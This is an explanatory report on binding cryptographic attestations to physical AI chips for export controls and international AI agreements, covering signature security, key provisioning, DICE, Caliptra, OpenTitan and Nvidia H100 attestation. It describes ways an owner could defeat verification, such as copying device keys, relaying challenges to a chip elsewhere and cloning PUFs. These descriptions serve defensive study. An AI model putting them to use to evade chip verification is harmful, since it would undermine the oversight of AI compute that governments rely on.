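# Tying cryptographic attestations to physical AI chips

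## What a signature proves and what it leaves open

An attestation is a report that a device signs, giving its identity and the state of its firmware and configuration. It lets someone far away check what a machine is before trusting it with data or relying on its output. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who rent their computers. AI governance researchers want to apply the same technique to AI chips, the specialised processors (mostly Nvidia GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models.

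Tying attestations to physical AI chips has two main proposed uses. A government that restricts exports of these chips would want to know that a chip sold to a permitted buyer is still with that buyer, and states that sign an agreement limiting AI development would want evidence that the other signatories are complying. In both cases, officials would be drawing conclusions about physical objects, perhaps on another continent, from messages that arrive over a network. A cryptographic signature can show that somebody used a particular secret key. It doesn't by itself show which chip held the key, where that chip is or what it computed. Answering those questions depends on whether the key has stayed inside that one chip.

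### One exchange

Suppose a national export office wants to check on a chip in a data centre it has approved. The office is the verifier, the party that checks the attestation.

Each chip gets a key pair in the factory. The pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key that must stay secret and a public key that anyone may have. The manufacturer writes the public key and the chip's serial number into a certificate, a file that ties a public key to its owner. The manufacturer then signs the certificate with its own private key.

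Some months later the office sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip computes a hash of its firmware. A hash function condenses data of any length into a string of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for signatures, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given hash, or two inputs that yield the same hash. Altered firmware therefore gives a different hash. Engineers call the firmware's hash a measurement. The chip puts its serial number, the measurement and the nonce into a report, hashes the report, and computes the signature from that hash and the private key. Then it sends the report, the signature and the certificate to the office.

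The office checks the signature on the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, which it obtained beforehand. It then checks the signature on the report with the chip's public key, which is in the certificate. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent, because someone could be replaying an old reply. It also looks up the measurement in its list of accepted firmware versions. Whoever maintains that list must be trustworthy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems that help to judge grant applications, warns of a conflict of interest when an agency maintains the approved values for its own system.

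Real chips have more signatures to check, but the reasoning is the same as in the simple case. On an Nvidia GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the device key (the long-lived secret unique to that chip) certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia's root key.

### What the mathematics guarantees

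Cryptographers' definition of a secure signature comes from *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first takes a security parameter k, which roughly sets the key length, and generates a public key P and a secret key S. The second uses S to produce a signature s for a message M. The third, Verify(P, M, s), returns true or false.

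The definition then imagines an attacker who knows P but not S. The attacker may ask the real signer for signatures on any messages at all, and may choose each message after studying the earlier signatures. To win, the attacker must produce a valid signature on just one message that the signer never signed. The message can be gibberish. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time and for every constant c,

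Pr[Verify(P, M, s) = true, and the signer never signed M] < 1/k^c

once k is large enough. In words, the chance of a forgery shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length.

This standard assumes a powerful attacker, which suits attestation well. Goldwasser et al. were thinking of a notary who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. A chip that answers challenges is in a similar position, because strangers choose the nonces it signs. If the signature scheme meets the definition, even years of collected replies from a chip won't usefully help an attacker forge the next one.

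The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The NIST standard approves three signature methods, RSA and two that use elliptic curves, and NIST does not expect any of them to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) discusses RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as the systems at issue, and stresses that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A software company can ship a new signature scheme in an update, but a device key fixed in silicon may have to last as long as the chip.

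Even if the assumption holds, the definition leaves two large gaps for hardware. It presupposes that the attacker lacks the secret key S, but someone with a copy can run the ordinary signing algorithm and has no need to forge anything. NIST qualifies its standard in the same way, noting that security depends on keeping private keys secret and that an implementation that conforms to the standard may still be insecure.

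The definition of forgery also excludes getting a genuine signature from the real signer and passing it on, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. This matters a great deal for chips, because an owner could receive a challenge at an approved site, forward it to the genuine chip in another country and return the chip's answer. The signature in this relay attack is valid, and the nonce does not prevent it, since the genuine chip signed the fresh nonce.

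### From a valid signature to a claim about a chip

In its standard, NIST distinguishes verifying a signature, which is arithmetic, from validating it, which also requires assurance about who owns the key. A signature can pass verification without that assurance, so, as NIST notes, anyone could make a consistent key pair, sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States.

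An export office or a treaty inspectorate needs to know much more than who owns a key. It wants to infer from the signature what a particular machine did. The conclusions this requires are listed separately below.

| Conclusion | Kind of claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed this report after the challenge went out | Mathematics | The underlying problem is hard and the nonce was unpredictable |
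| Only this chip holds the key | Hardware and people | Nobody kept a copy at the factory and nobody has since read the key out of the chip |
| The chip is genuine and is the registered one | Mathematics for the signature on the certificate, people for the rest | The maker certifies only real chips and the register matches the right serial number to the right buyer |
| The chip is at this place | Places | A measurement or an inspection puts it there |
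| It did this work | Mathematics or hardware, depending on the method | A proof covers the computation, or trustworthy hardware recorded it |
| It did no other work | Hardware and places | The record of activity is complete |

The later rows all depend on the row about exclusive possession, because if a second copy of the key exists, the chip they refer to may not have taken part in the exchange at all. This is already a concern at the factory. NIST notes that when an outside party generates a key pair for its eventual owner, everyone has to trust that party not to impersonate the owner. The same applies to a chip maker that creates keys and loads them into chips.

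Confidence that a chip is genuine also depends on trust in its manufacturer. The office can verify mathematically that the manufacturer signed a certificate, but not that the certificate was signed for a real chip. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency, and finds nothing in the design of attestation protocols to stop them from issuing valid attestations for a fake device. This might not worry an American export office, since the leading manufacturer is an American company, but it would probably worry a Chinese inspector under a treaty with the United States.

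Existing attestation reports contain no information about where the computer is. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, examines attestation for confidential virtual machines, which the processor isolates as a whole from the computer's operator. The signed report covers the processor model, the version of the processor's internal code and the state of the software at launch. A computer moved across a border can keep producing the same valid report.

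### Two worlds with the same messages

The content of a reply can't show whether it came from the registered chip or from someone with a copy of its private key. The chip may be in the approved data centre, where it receives the nonce and signs its report. Or somebody may have copied the key onto a laptop in a different country, while the chip has gone to a buyer the export office would never have approved or been taken apart in a laboratory. In that case, a short program on the laptop can respond to the nonce by signing a report that contains the chip's serial number, the nonce and a measurement from the approved list.

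The office applies Verify(P, M, s) and the other checks to the reply it receives. The replies in the two worlds can be identical bit for bit if the signature method is deterministic, and they come from the same probability distribution if the method mixes in a random number. Any test takes the reply as input, so it must give the same verdict in both worlds, or give each verdict equally often in both. Longer nonces, extra certificates and a thousand repeated challenges don't change this.

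Bayes' rule puts it compactly. Write A for the world with the chip and B for the world with the laptop:

P(A | reply) / P(B | reply) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(reply | A) / P(reply | B)]

The last factor is 1, so the office ends with exactly the odds it started with.

The reply is still useful because it rules out everyone without access to the key, which is nearly everyone. If an office has good reason to think that copying a key costs far more than a smuggled chip is worth, it can assign B a small probability beforehand, and a valid reply leaves that probability small. But that reason has to come from knowledge of how the chip is built and of the people who hold it.

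If a chip's signing key is stolen, neither the identity nor the firmware measurement can be trusted. Code on the genuine chip inspects the firmware to produce the hash, but someone with the stolen key can paste a hash into a report and sign it on a laptop. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how an attacker with stolen keys can pass off an open, fully observable machine to cloud users as an isolated one.

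Proposals for locating AI chips are vulnerable to key copying. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider an owner who reads a chip's key and loads it onto another chip, which then answers challenges from wherever the owner likes. They conclude that such schemes require keys that chip owners cannot read. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, raise the same concern, that an owner could leave a decoy in the approved building and move the real chip elsewhere.

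To tell these cases apart, the office needs evidence beyond the content of the reply. It could time the reply, since a signal cannot travel faster than light and a quick answer therefore means the responder is nearby. Timing would expose a laptop answering from the wrong continent, but not a decoy laptop in the approved data centre. An inspector who finds the chip on site has better evidence.

Tee and Happel instead propose to stop relying on the key. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips, which affect how a GPU behaves in a suitably designed test. The verifier would send a fresh seed for the test and compare the result with results recorded before the chip was sold. A copy of the key alone would then be useless to the laptop. But the two-worlds argument still applies in a new form, because the office must now believe that no other machine can simulate the chip's behaviour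 quickly enough. Tee and Happel call this a difficult condition, and they have not yet shown that their test meets it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

One alternative to trusting hardware is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For AI, the statement might be that a certain model gives a certain output for a certain input. The public part, x, contains the input, the output and a hash that commits the prover to the model's weights. The secret part, w, is the weights themselves. The prover shows that it knows a w for which R(x, w) holds, where R is a set of equations that encodes every step of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) states that the proof certifies the requested inference or training task when R binds together the model, the input and the computation.

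A proof of this kind supports the conclusion "it did this work" better than attestation does, because it relies on no secret in the chip, so an owner gains nothing by opening the chip. The obstacle is that producing a proof takes a lot of computation, though checking one takes little, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews twenty hardware designs for producing proofs faster. Only three have results on a machine-learning model, in each case a convolutional network, a type best known from image recognition and usually far smaller than today's language models. In April 2026 *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still judged the gap to large language models substantial, and treated such proofs as a complement to attestation for the time being.

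Proofs may quickly become easier to produce, but even if producing them took no effort, they would not show which hardware ran the model. Suppose an approved GPU in an approved data centre and a smuggled cluster each run the same model on the same input and produce a proof from the same x and w. The two proofs would be as indistinguishable as the signatures were, because the equations in R describe additions and multiplications and contain no term for a chip's serial number or location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies this gap in systems for verifying remote work, which do not bind a result to a specific physical accelerator at a specific place on the network.

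One could extend R to also require a valid signature from the chip's device key. The proof would then show that the prover obtained a signature from that key, but the office would have the same problem it had with the laptop.

The words "and no other" raise a separate difficulty, because a company could prove that it carried out an approved training run on Monday and still run a forbidden one on the same chips on Tuesday. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of computing power are as claimed from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. Zero-knowledge proofs help only with declared uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the declared work ran, leaving confirmation of that to zero-knowledge proofs or to repeating the computation, and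 examines whether a power meter could reveal any undeclared work.

Supporting a claim that nothing else happened requires checking everything within some boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets that boundary around a whole data centre. Its design records a hash of everything that passes through the data centre's outside connections, so that an auditor can later demand the matching data. The cryptography is routine, but the design works only if physical monitoring of the building ensures that no other connection exists. It does not address computing power that the operator has hidden elsewhere.

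### The owner as adversary

Cloud customers tolerate most of these gaps without much trouble. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine wants protection from other tenants and from the provider's software. It relies on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what was loaded. The makers of these processors do not promise to resist attackers with physical access. In effect they assume, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain, that the machine is in a trustworthy data centre. That assumption usually holds, and the hospital also has a contract with the provider that it can enforce in court.

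When AI chips are subject to export controls or a treaty, the party holding them may be the one being inspected. O'Gara and colleagues say this threat model differs from that of much past work on chip security, which aimed to protect users' secrets from attackers, because the user may now be the attacker. The owner has the chip in its own building for years, decides who comes in, and can buy spare chips and practise attacks on them, ruining them in the process. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the operator controls the machines' workload, number formats, clocks and idle states, while the inspector can trust only one meter. Tee and Happel, citing Nvidia's documentation, point out that Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing, the feature that produces its GPUs' attestations, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access.

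How bad this is depends on the use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls presuppose that someone can verify who ends up using a chip and can detect diversion through third countries, though the controls themselves provide no way to do either. The opponent there may be a smuggler or a front company with a limited budget, for whom extracting keys chip by chip could well cost more than it earns. With international agreements, the opponent is a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume well-resourced states that actively try to defeat verification, and they say the main security issue in having chips attest to their location is protecting the chip's private key. Ansari adds that the hardware mechanisms that treaties need most are also the least mature.

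An owner's willingness to be caught matters as much as their money. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale that runs from owners who spend little and greatly fear discovery, through owners who spend heavily but in secret, to owners who spend heavily and do not mind being discovered. An owner working in secret must extract the key without leaving a dead or missing chip for the next inspector to find, while one who does not mind discovery can destroy as many chips as the extraction takes.

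## How a chip is given a secret key of its own

How hard it is to copy a chip's key depends partly on how the key got into the chip and who handled it along the way. In modern designs, the chip usually stores a random number, called the device secret, and computes its device key from that number every time it starts. Anyone who learns the device secret can compute the same key.

### Injected and home-grown secrets

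Chips often store the device secret in fuses, microscopic links that a current can permanently alter. Each fuse holds one bit. The factory can generate the secret on its own equipment and burn it into the fuses, which engineers call key injection. *ZTEE*, an essay by the blockchain research company Flashbots on securing the chip supply chain, gives the example of a secret in Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE. Flashbots rules out injection because whoever generated the secret can keep a copy.

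The chip can instead generate the number itself, with a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. Apple does this for the Secure Enclave, the security processor in its devices. In the cleanest layout, only the noise circuit is wired to write to the memory that holds the secret, so no outside machine can write a number there.

This removes the easiest way to copy the secret but leaves others. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to a chip during packaging and testing, and one of them might read out the secret while the chip is still unprotected. The noise circuit might also be rigged so that its designer can predict its output. A tester can sample the output and check that the bits look random, but a circuit that encrypted a counter with its designer's key would pass the same test.

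Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed recipe for device identity, describes a compromise in which the chip mixes a number of its own with one from the factory:

device secret = KDF(internal number, external number)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a kind of hash that turns secret inputs into new secrets. Each number has at least 256 random bits. A dishonest factory worker who keeps the external number can't compute the device secret from it, and a poor noise circuit weakens the secret less than it would if it were the only source of randomness.

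However the number was made, someone who opens the chip's package has a fair chance of reading it from the fuses under a microscope, because a blown fuse is large by the standards of a modern chip. Caliptra, an open design for a hardware root of trust (the part of a chip that holds its first secret and first code), therefore stores the device secret in encrypted form. According to the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, only the hardware can access the decryption key. That key is built into the chip's logic and is shared by a whole class of chips, so an attacker who learned it could use it to decrypt the secret in the fuses of any chip in the class.

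### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) replaces the stored number with bits derived from the small differences between circuits, since no factory can make two exactly alike. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight mismatches between its transistors mean that most cells tend to settle at the same value each time.

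But temperature, voltage and ageing flip some of the bits, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. Suppose five cells read 10110 at the factory. The chip picks a random secret bit, say 1, and repeats it to get 11111. It then marks the positions where the two strings differ, 01001, and stores that string in ordinary memory. Months later, the cells read 10010, with one error. Flipping the marked positions gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1. The stored string can be public because, if the cells are unbiased, it is equally consistent with a secret bit of 0 or 1.

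If each cell misreads one time in ten, this vote fails less than 1% of the time. But a 256-bit key built from such votes would still be wrong in almost nine out of ten startups. Practical designs need stronger error-correcting codes, and the correction circuit is another place where the secret might leak.

One kind of attack targets PUFs that respond to many different challenges. In some of these PUFs, two signals race along paths selected by the challenge, and the response records which arrives first. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) trained machine-learning models on collections of challenges and responses, and the models then predicted almost all further responses. This worked for simple signal-racing PUFs of any size and for several more complicated types up to a certain size. The attacker needs a computer and a supply of responses,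 but never has to open the chip. The attack matters little for a PUF used only to produce a key, because its response never leaves the chip.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) attacked the memory-cell type in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*. Once they knew one chip's response, they used a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for cutting and rewiring circuits, to make a second chip give the same response. This takes physical access and expensive equipment. An attacker who only wants to forge attestations doesn't need the second chip, because reading the first chip's response already reveals the key.

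So the key's security depends on how hard the PUF's response is to read, not on whether the PUF can be cloned. PUFs may well be harder to read than fuses. The memory-cell type holds nothing to photograph when the power is off, and Flashbots argues that a good PUF covers the whole chip, so that drilling into it changes the response and destroys the key. Flashbots favours combining a PUF with a noise circuit, which would force an attacker to defeat both. Axiado, which makes server security chips, already uses a PUF commercially with Caliptra to give each chip its identity.

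### The certificate

A verifier has no reason to trust a new device key until the manufacturer vouches for it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how the manufacturer can do this on the production line.

1. The chip arrives in a raw state. A test machine unlocks it, checks that it works and burns in the passwords that later steps require.
2. The machine moves the chip to its manufacturing state. Fuses record each change of state, so the chip can never go back.
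3. The machine has the device secret burned in, along with hashes of the public keys that may sign firmware.
4. The chip computes its device key pair and outputs a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and a keyed hash of the request.
5. The machine forwards the request to a hardware security module, a hardened computer that guards the manufacturer's signing key. The module checks the keyed hash and signs the certificate.
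6. The machine moves the chip to its production state, which closes the debugging connections.

The certificate expires on 31 December 9999, and the manufacturer cannot renew it. Reopening a production chip for debugging requires an authorised signature, and when this happens, Caliptra clears its keys and substitutes a publicly known dummy secret.

CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that in the first version of Caliptra, someone between the chip and the security module could get a genuine certificate without knowing the device secret, by submitting their own request for a key they had made on a laptop. The keyed hash in step 4 is meant to prevent this. Someone who controls injection could also burn the same secret into two chips, which would then share one key.

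Google describes a variant in which the factory issues no certificates. The manufacturer keeps a database of hashed public keys, and an online service certifies any listed key on request. The service doesn't check that the requester holds the private key, since the certificate is useless without that key. The database must be protected, because anyone who can add an entry to it can get a key of their own certified as a genuine chip's.

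| Step | Who could end up with a usable key | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Factory generates the secret and injects it | Whoever runs the generator or the injection equipment | A promise to destroy the original |
| Chip generates the secret | Anyone who can read the chip before it enters production, or who designed a rigged noise circuit | Locked debugging connections, tests of the circuit |
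| Chip mixes both | Someone who gets both numbers | The two numbers have different origins |
| PUF produces the secret | Anyone who can read the response during setup | Circuitry that never outputs the response |
| Manufacturer certifies the public key | Someone who slips in a public key of their own | The keyed hash, control of the database |

A buyer who distrusts the factory can also add a random number to a Caliptra chip after delivery, using spare fuses. The chip mixes this number with the device secret to derive a second identity key, which somebody who copied the device secret at the factory can't compute. When registering the new key, the buyer still has to be sure that it comes from the chip in hand, since a thief with the device secret could certify a false key remotely. A treaty inspector might use the same feature, supplying the number in person and keeping it from the owner.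 Even a manufacturer with a full list of device secrets would then be unable to imitate the chip without further access to it.

### Starting up

The chip has to keep untrusted code away from the secret, so it uses secure boot, which runs only signed code. The first instructions come from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. The ROM code loads the next piece of firmware and the public key for checking its signature, then hashes the key. If the hash matches the one in the fuses and the signature is valid, the chip runs the firmware. Fuses also hold a minimum version number, to stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw. Caliptra can also require a second signature from the chip's owner.

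Secure boot gives a distant verifier no information about what ran, so measured boot keeps a record. Each stage measures the next before starting it and stores the measurement, a hash, with the root of trust. Measured boot doesn't block anything by itself, so a chip with malicious firmware will still start up and record that firmware's hash.

The record is also reliable only if the code that does the hashing is. Caliptra measures its own firmware, but in its basic mode it receives the measurements of the surrounding chip's firmware from that chip. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip among the threats to Caliptra, with no countermeasure in that entry. Caliptra's ROM can also hold only eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the surrounding chip sends more, attestation must be disabled until the next full restart.

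### A key that depends on the firmware

If a chip signed every report with one fixed key, malicious firmware with access to the key could report any hash. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by making the key depend on the firmware.

The first step appears in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Write S₀ for the device secret, C₁ for the first code to run after the DICE step, and H for a hash function. Then

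S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(C₁))

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. Its output depends on a secret key, here S₀, as well as on the data, and nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the key. The chip then shuts off access to S₀ until the next restart, and starts C₁ with S₁ in hand. Google's profile repeats the step for each later stage, using its KDF in place of HMAC:

Sₙ₊₁ = KDF(Sₙ, H(Cₙ₊₁))

In Google's version, the hash also covers the configuration, the keys allowed to sign code, and whether the chip is in debug mode. Each secret seeds a key pair. Before handing over control, each stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and measurement, then destroys or locks its own secret.

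A small example replaces the keyed hash with multiplication, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the device secret is 37, the bootloader (the first stage) has measurement 12, and the main firmware has measurement 25. The bootloader receives 40, the remainder from 37 × 12 = 444. The firmware receives 91, the remainder from 40 × 25 = 1000.

| Case | Device secret | Bootloader measurement | Bootloader's secret | Firmware measurement | Firmware's secret |
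|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code | 37 | 12 | 40 | 25 | 91 |
| Changed firmware | 37 | 12 | 40 | 26 | 30 |
| Changed bootloader | 37 | 13 | 77 | 25 | 6 |
| Same code, other chip | 38 | 12 | 52 | 25 | 88 |

The changed firmware gets 30, so it can't sign with the key that grows out of 91. It does get a valid certificate for its own key, but that certificate gives its measurement as 26, and a verifier who accepts only 25 will reject it. Changing the bootloader alters everything after it, even with the same firmware. (Multiplication is of course a terrible choice for real use, because anyone who knows 91 and 25 can divide and recover 40. HMAC prevents that.)

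In the same example, the damage from a leak depends on which secret leaks. If a bug exposes 91, the manufacturer can patch the firmware, and the patched version gets a new secret that the attacker can't compute from 91. If 40 leaks, the attacker can compute the secret of every firmware version that this bootloader will ever start, so the manufacturer has to replace the bootloader. If 37 leaks, replacing the firmware or bootloader doesn't help, because the attacker can compute every later secret from 37 and the approved measurements.

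Another limitation of DICE is that it doesn't measure the code that performs its first step, and the standard lets manufacturers make that code updatable. An update can leave all the secrets unchanged, so a verifier who relies on DICE also relies on the manufacturer's update process.

Caliptra adds a layer. Its device key comes from the device secret alone, so it stays the same for the chip's life, and only the ROM code may use it. The device key certifies the key that includes the owner's number. That key certifies the first firmware's key, which in turn certifies the key of the firmware that handles attestation requests. Every certificate carries two signatures, one from an elliptic-curve method and one from ML-DSA, a newer method meant to resist quantum computers. This partly addresses the risk that the mathematics behind a device key will be broken while the chip is still in use.

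### Two open designs

According to Microsoft, it founded Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware designed to be built into larger chips, including data-centre CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, publishes the code and announced version 2.1 of the hardware code in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Microsoft reports "broad adoption" since the first version. Google (2024) describes Caliptra as part of its server security architecture, for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). Neither company names an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra, so its use in AI hardware is plausible but fairly hard to confirm.

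OpenTitan is mainly a separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that laptops containing the first version, a chip made by Nuvoton, were on sale. Google expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year. Caliptra reuses parts of the design. Other OpenTitan designs are meant to be built into larger chips, but the newest, announced in August in lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), is for wearables and other small devices.

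Openness lets outsiders look for mistakes in the design. The security firm NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, checking among other things whether measurements could silently go missing and whether the defences against fault injection were sound. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC went further and tested finished OpenTitan chips. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes exposing the silicon with acid and precision milling, then trying to disturb it with lasers and to infer its keys from physical side effects of its computations. The test tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat the work. The institute did the evaluation with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan. Its summary doesn't report how much effort it would take to extract a key, which is the figure an export office would most want.

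A published design can't show that the chip a customer receives matches it. The code must first be turned into a layout, the detailed image that the factory prints. Chip factories generally forbid their customers to publish the layout because it reveals how the manufacturing process works. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with open files was at 130 nanometres, many generations behind the one used for leading AI chips. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, testing after manufacture and the security of the production line outside Caliptra's scope. An outsider can therefore read how Caliptra uses the device secret but can't tell who else, if anyone, has a copy.

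CHIPS Alliance also excludes attacks that involve opening the package, although it advises chip makers to shield the fuses. The exclusion suits a cloud company but not an inspector who distrusts the chip's owner.

### On the chip or beside it

Caliptra sits inside the processor, while OpenTitan's first chip sits separately on the circuit board. NVIDIA (2025) calls a root of trust inside the processor internal and one on a separate chip external.

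An external root of trust is a specialised part that can protect a whole machine. Google's Titan chips, for example, sit between a server's main processors and the memory that holds their startup firmware. They can check the firmware and, in the latest designs, restore the entire machine after a failure. A buyer can also get an external root of trust from a supplier other than the processor's manufacturer, which could matter to a government that distrusts that manufacturer.

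The weak point is the fairly slow connection on the board through which the external root-of-trust chip reads the firmware. An attacker can insert a small device there that sends approved firmware to the root-of-trust chip and something else to the processor. CHIPS Alliance considers this feasible for attackers of reasonable skill. A more basic problem for anyone tracking AI chips is that the key identifies the root-of-trust chip rather than the accelerator. An owner could perhaps move that chip, or the whole board, and the verifier would still receive a valid signature even though no accelerator was attached.

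A root of trust inside the accelerator makes both attacks much harder, because there is no exposed wire to tap and the key can't be moved without the accelerator unless someone extracts it. But the verifier then has to trust the accelerator's manufacturer for the key as well as the chip. Google uses both kinds of root of trust together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, for treaties, an open-source security processor be placed next to the AI chip and both be sealed in one enclosure that erases their keys if anyone tampers with it. The processor could then be built from a design that all parties had inspected, and the enclosure would protect the wiring between the two chips. This depends on an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a determined state, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise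 on security.

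## How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain an internal root of trust, and some of their circuit boards also carry an external one. Nvidia introduced the internal root of trust and measured boot in its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. Earlier GPUs such as the A100 lack both, and the scheme doesn't extend to consumer graphics cards, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

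Nvidia publishes its verification tools and part of its driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU, but most of the rest of the system sits inside the GPU or comes only as compiled programs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how an H100 in confidential mode starts up, identifies itself and exchanges data with a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to the open parts of the driver, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed parts from outside, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their account is therefore more reliable on what passes between the computer and the GPU than on what happens inside the GPU.

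### Starting the GPU

An H100 contains several small processors that handle security and management. They start in a fixed order, and each one checks the next.

1. If the board has an external root of trust, a chip made by Microchip, it starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from read-only memory inside the GPU and checks the same firmware again.
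3. The driver places two more pieces of firmware in the computer's memory. It tells the FSP where to find the first piece and supplies its hash and signature.
4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first piece, which then checks the second and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's manager.

An owner who installs home-made firmware should therefore end up with a GPU that refuses to run it.

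The role of another processor, SEC2, is less clear. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an engineer puts SEC2 at the end of the startup chain. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the startup of Hopper and later GPUs with no role for SEC2. Sources also disagree about which processor signs the attestation. Gu and colleagues infer from the patents that SEC2 signs it and that only SEC2 can reach the device key, but according to the forum thread, an isolated part of the GSP's firmware signs it.

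Gu and colleagues found a similar conflict between the patents and a talk in which Nvidia credits the FSP. They argue that the discrepancy doesn't matter for security, because both processors are in the part of the system that everyone has to trust anyway. That is fair for a cloud customer, but an inspector estimating the cost of extracting the key would want to know which circuit holds it.

### Two keys and five certificates

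Nvidia burns a unique device key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. That description leaves open whether the factory or the chip generated it.

Each time the GPU starts, it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. It then signs a certificate for that key with the device key. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI confidentially on CPUs and GPUs, describes the same process.

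The GPU supplies this attestation certificate and a device identity certificate that Nvidia's provisioning authority signed at manufacture. The driver supplies the other three: a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and Nvidia's root certificate. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so no higher certificate authenticates it.

### The verifier's checks

In Nvidia's intended use, the verifier is a program in the confidential virtual machine that is about to send work to the GPU. The verifier first replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with matching certificates beneath it. It then checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root.

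This check detects a counterfeit chip, or a program on a laptop, whose key Nvidia never certified. It doesn't detect someone who presents a genuine GPU's certificates, since certificates aren't secret. It also can't detect a certificate that Nvidia signed for something other than a real GPU.

The verifier next checks each certificate with Nvidia's revocation service. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the signed reply gives the status as good, revoked or unknown. The request can include a nonce, which prevents someone from replaying an old "good" reply after Nvidia has revoked the certificate. A sample result for a newer GPU, published by Intel (2026), shows that the GPU's certificates, like Caliptra's, practically never expire, so revocation matters a great deal.

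If Nvidia knows that someone has stolen a GPU's key, it can block the GPU by revoking its certificate, but this doesn't help against a theft that nobody has noticed. Revocation also makes the genuine chip fail attestation, because the copy uses the same certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises anyone with a revoked GPU certificate to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.

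The verifier then requests the report and checks its signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. It confirms that the report contains the nonce the verifier sent. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, which stops an owner from pairing a certificate issued under one set of firmware with a report about another.

This check stops anyone who has only the certificates, edits a report, or replays an old one. An attacker can still pass it by using a stolen attestation key or by relaying the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere.

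Finally, the verifier checks the GPU's state. The report has 64 measurement records, each of which can hold a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier downloads Nvidia's file of reference values for each version, checks the file's signature and certificates, and compares the values with the records. The check fails if any value doesn't match.

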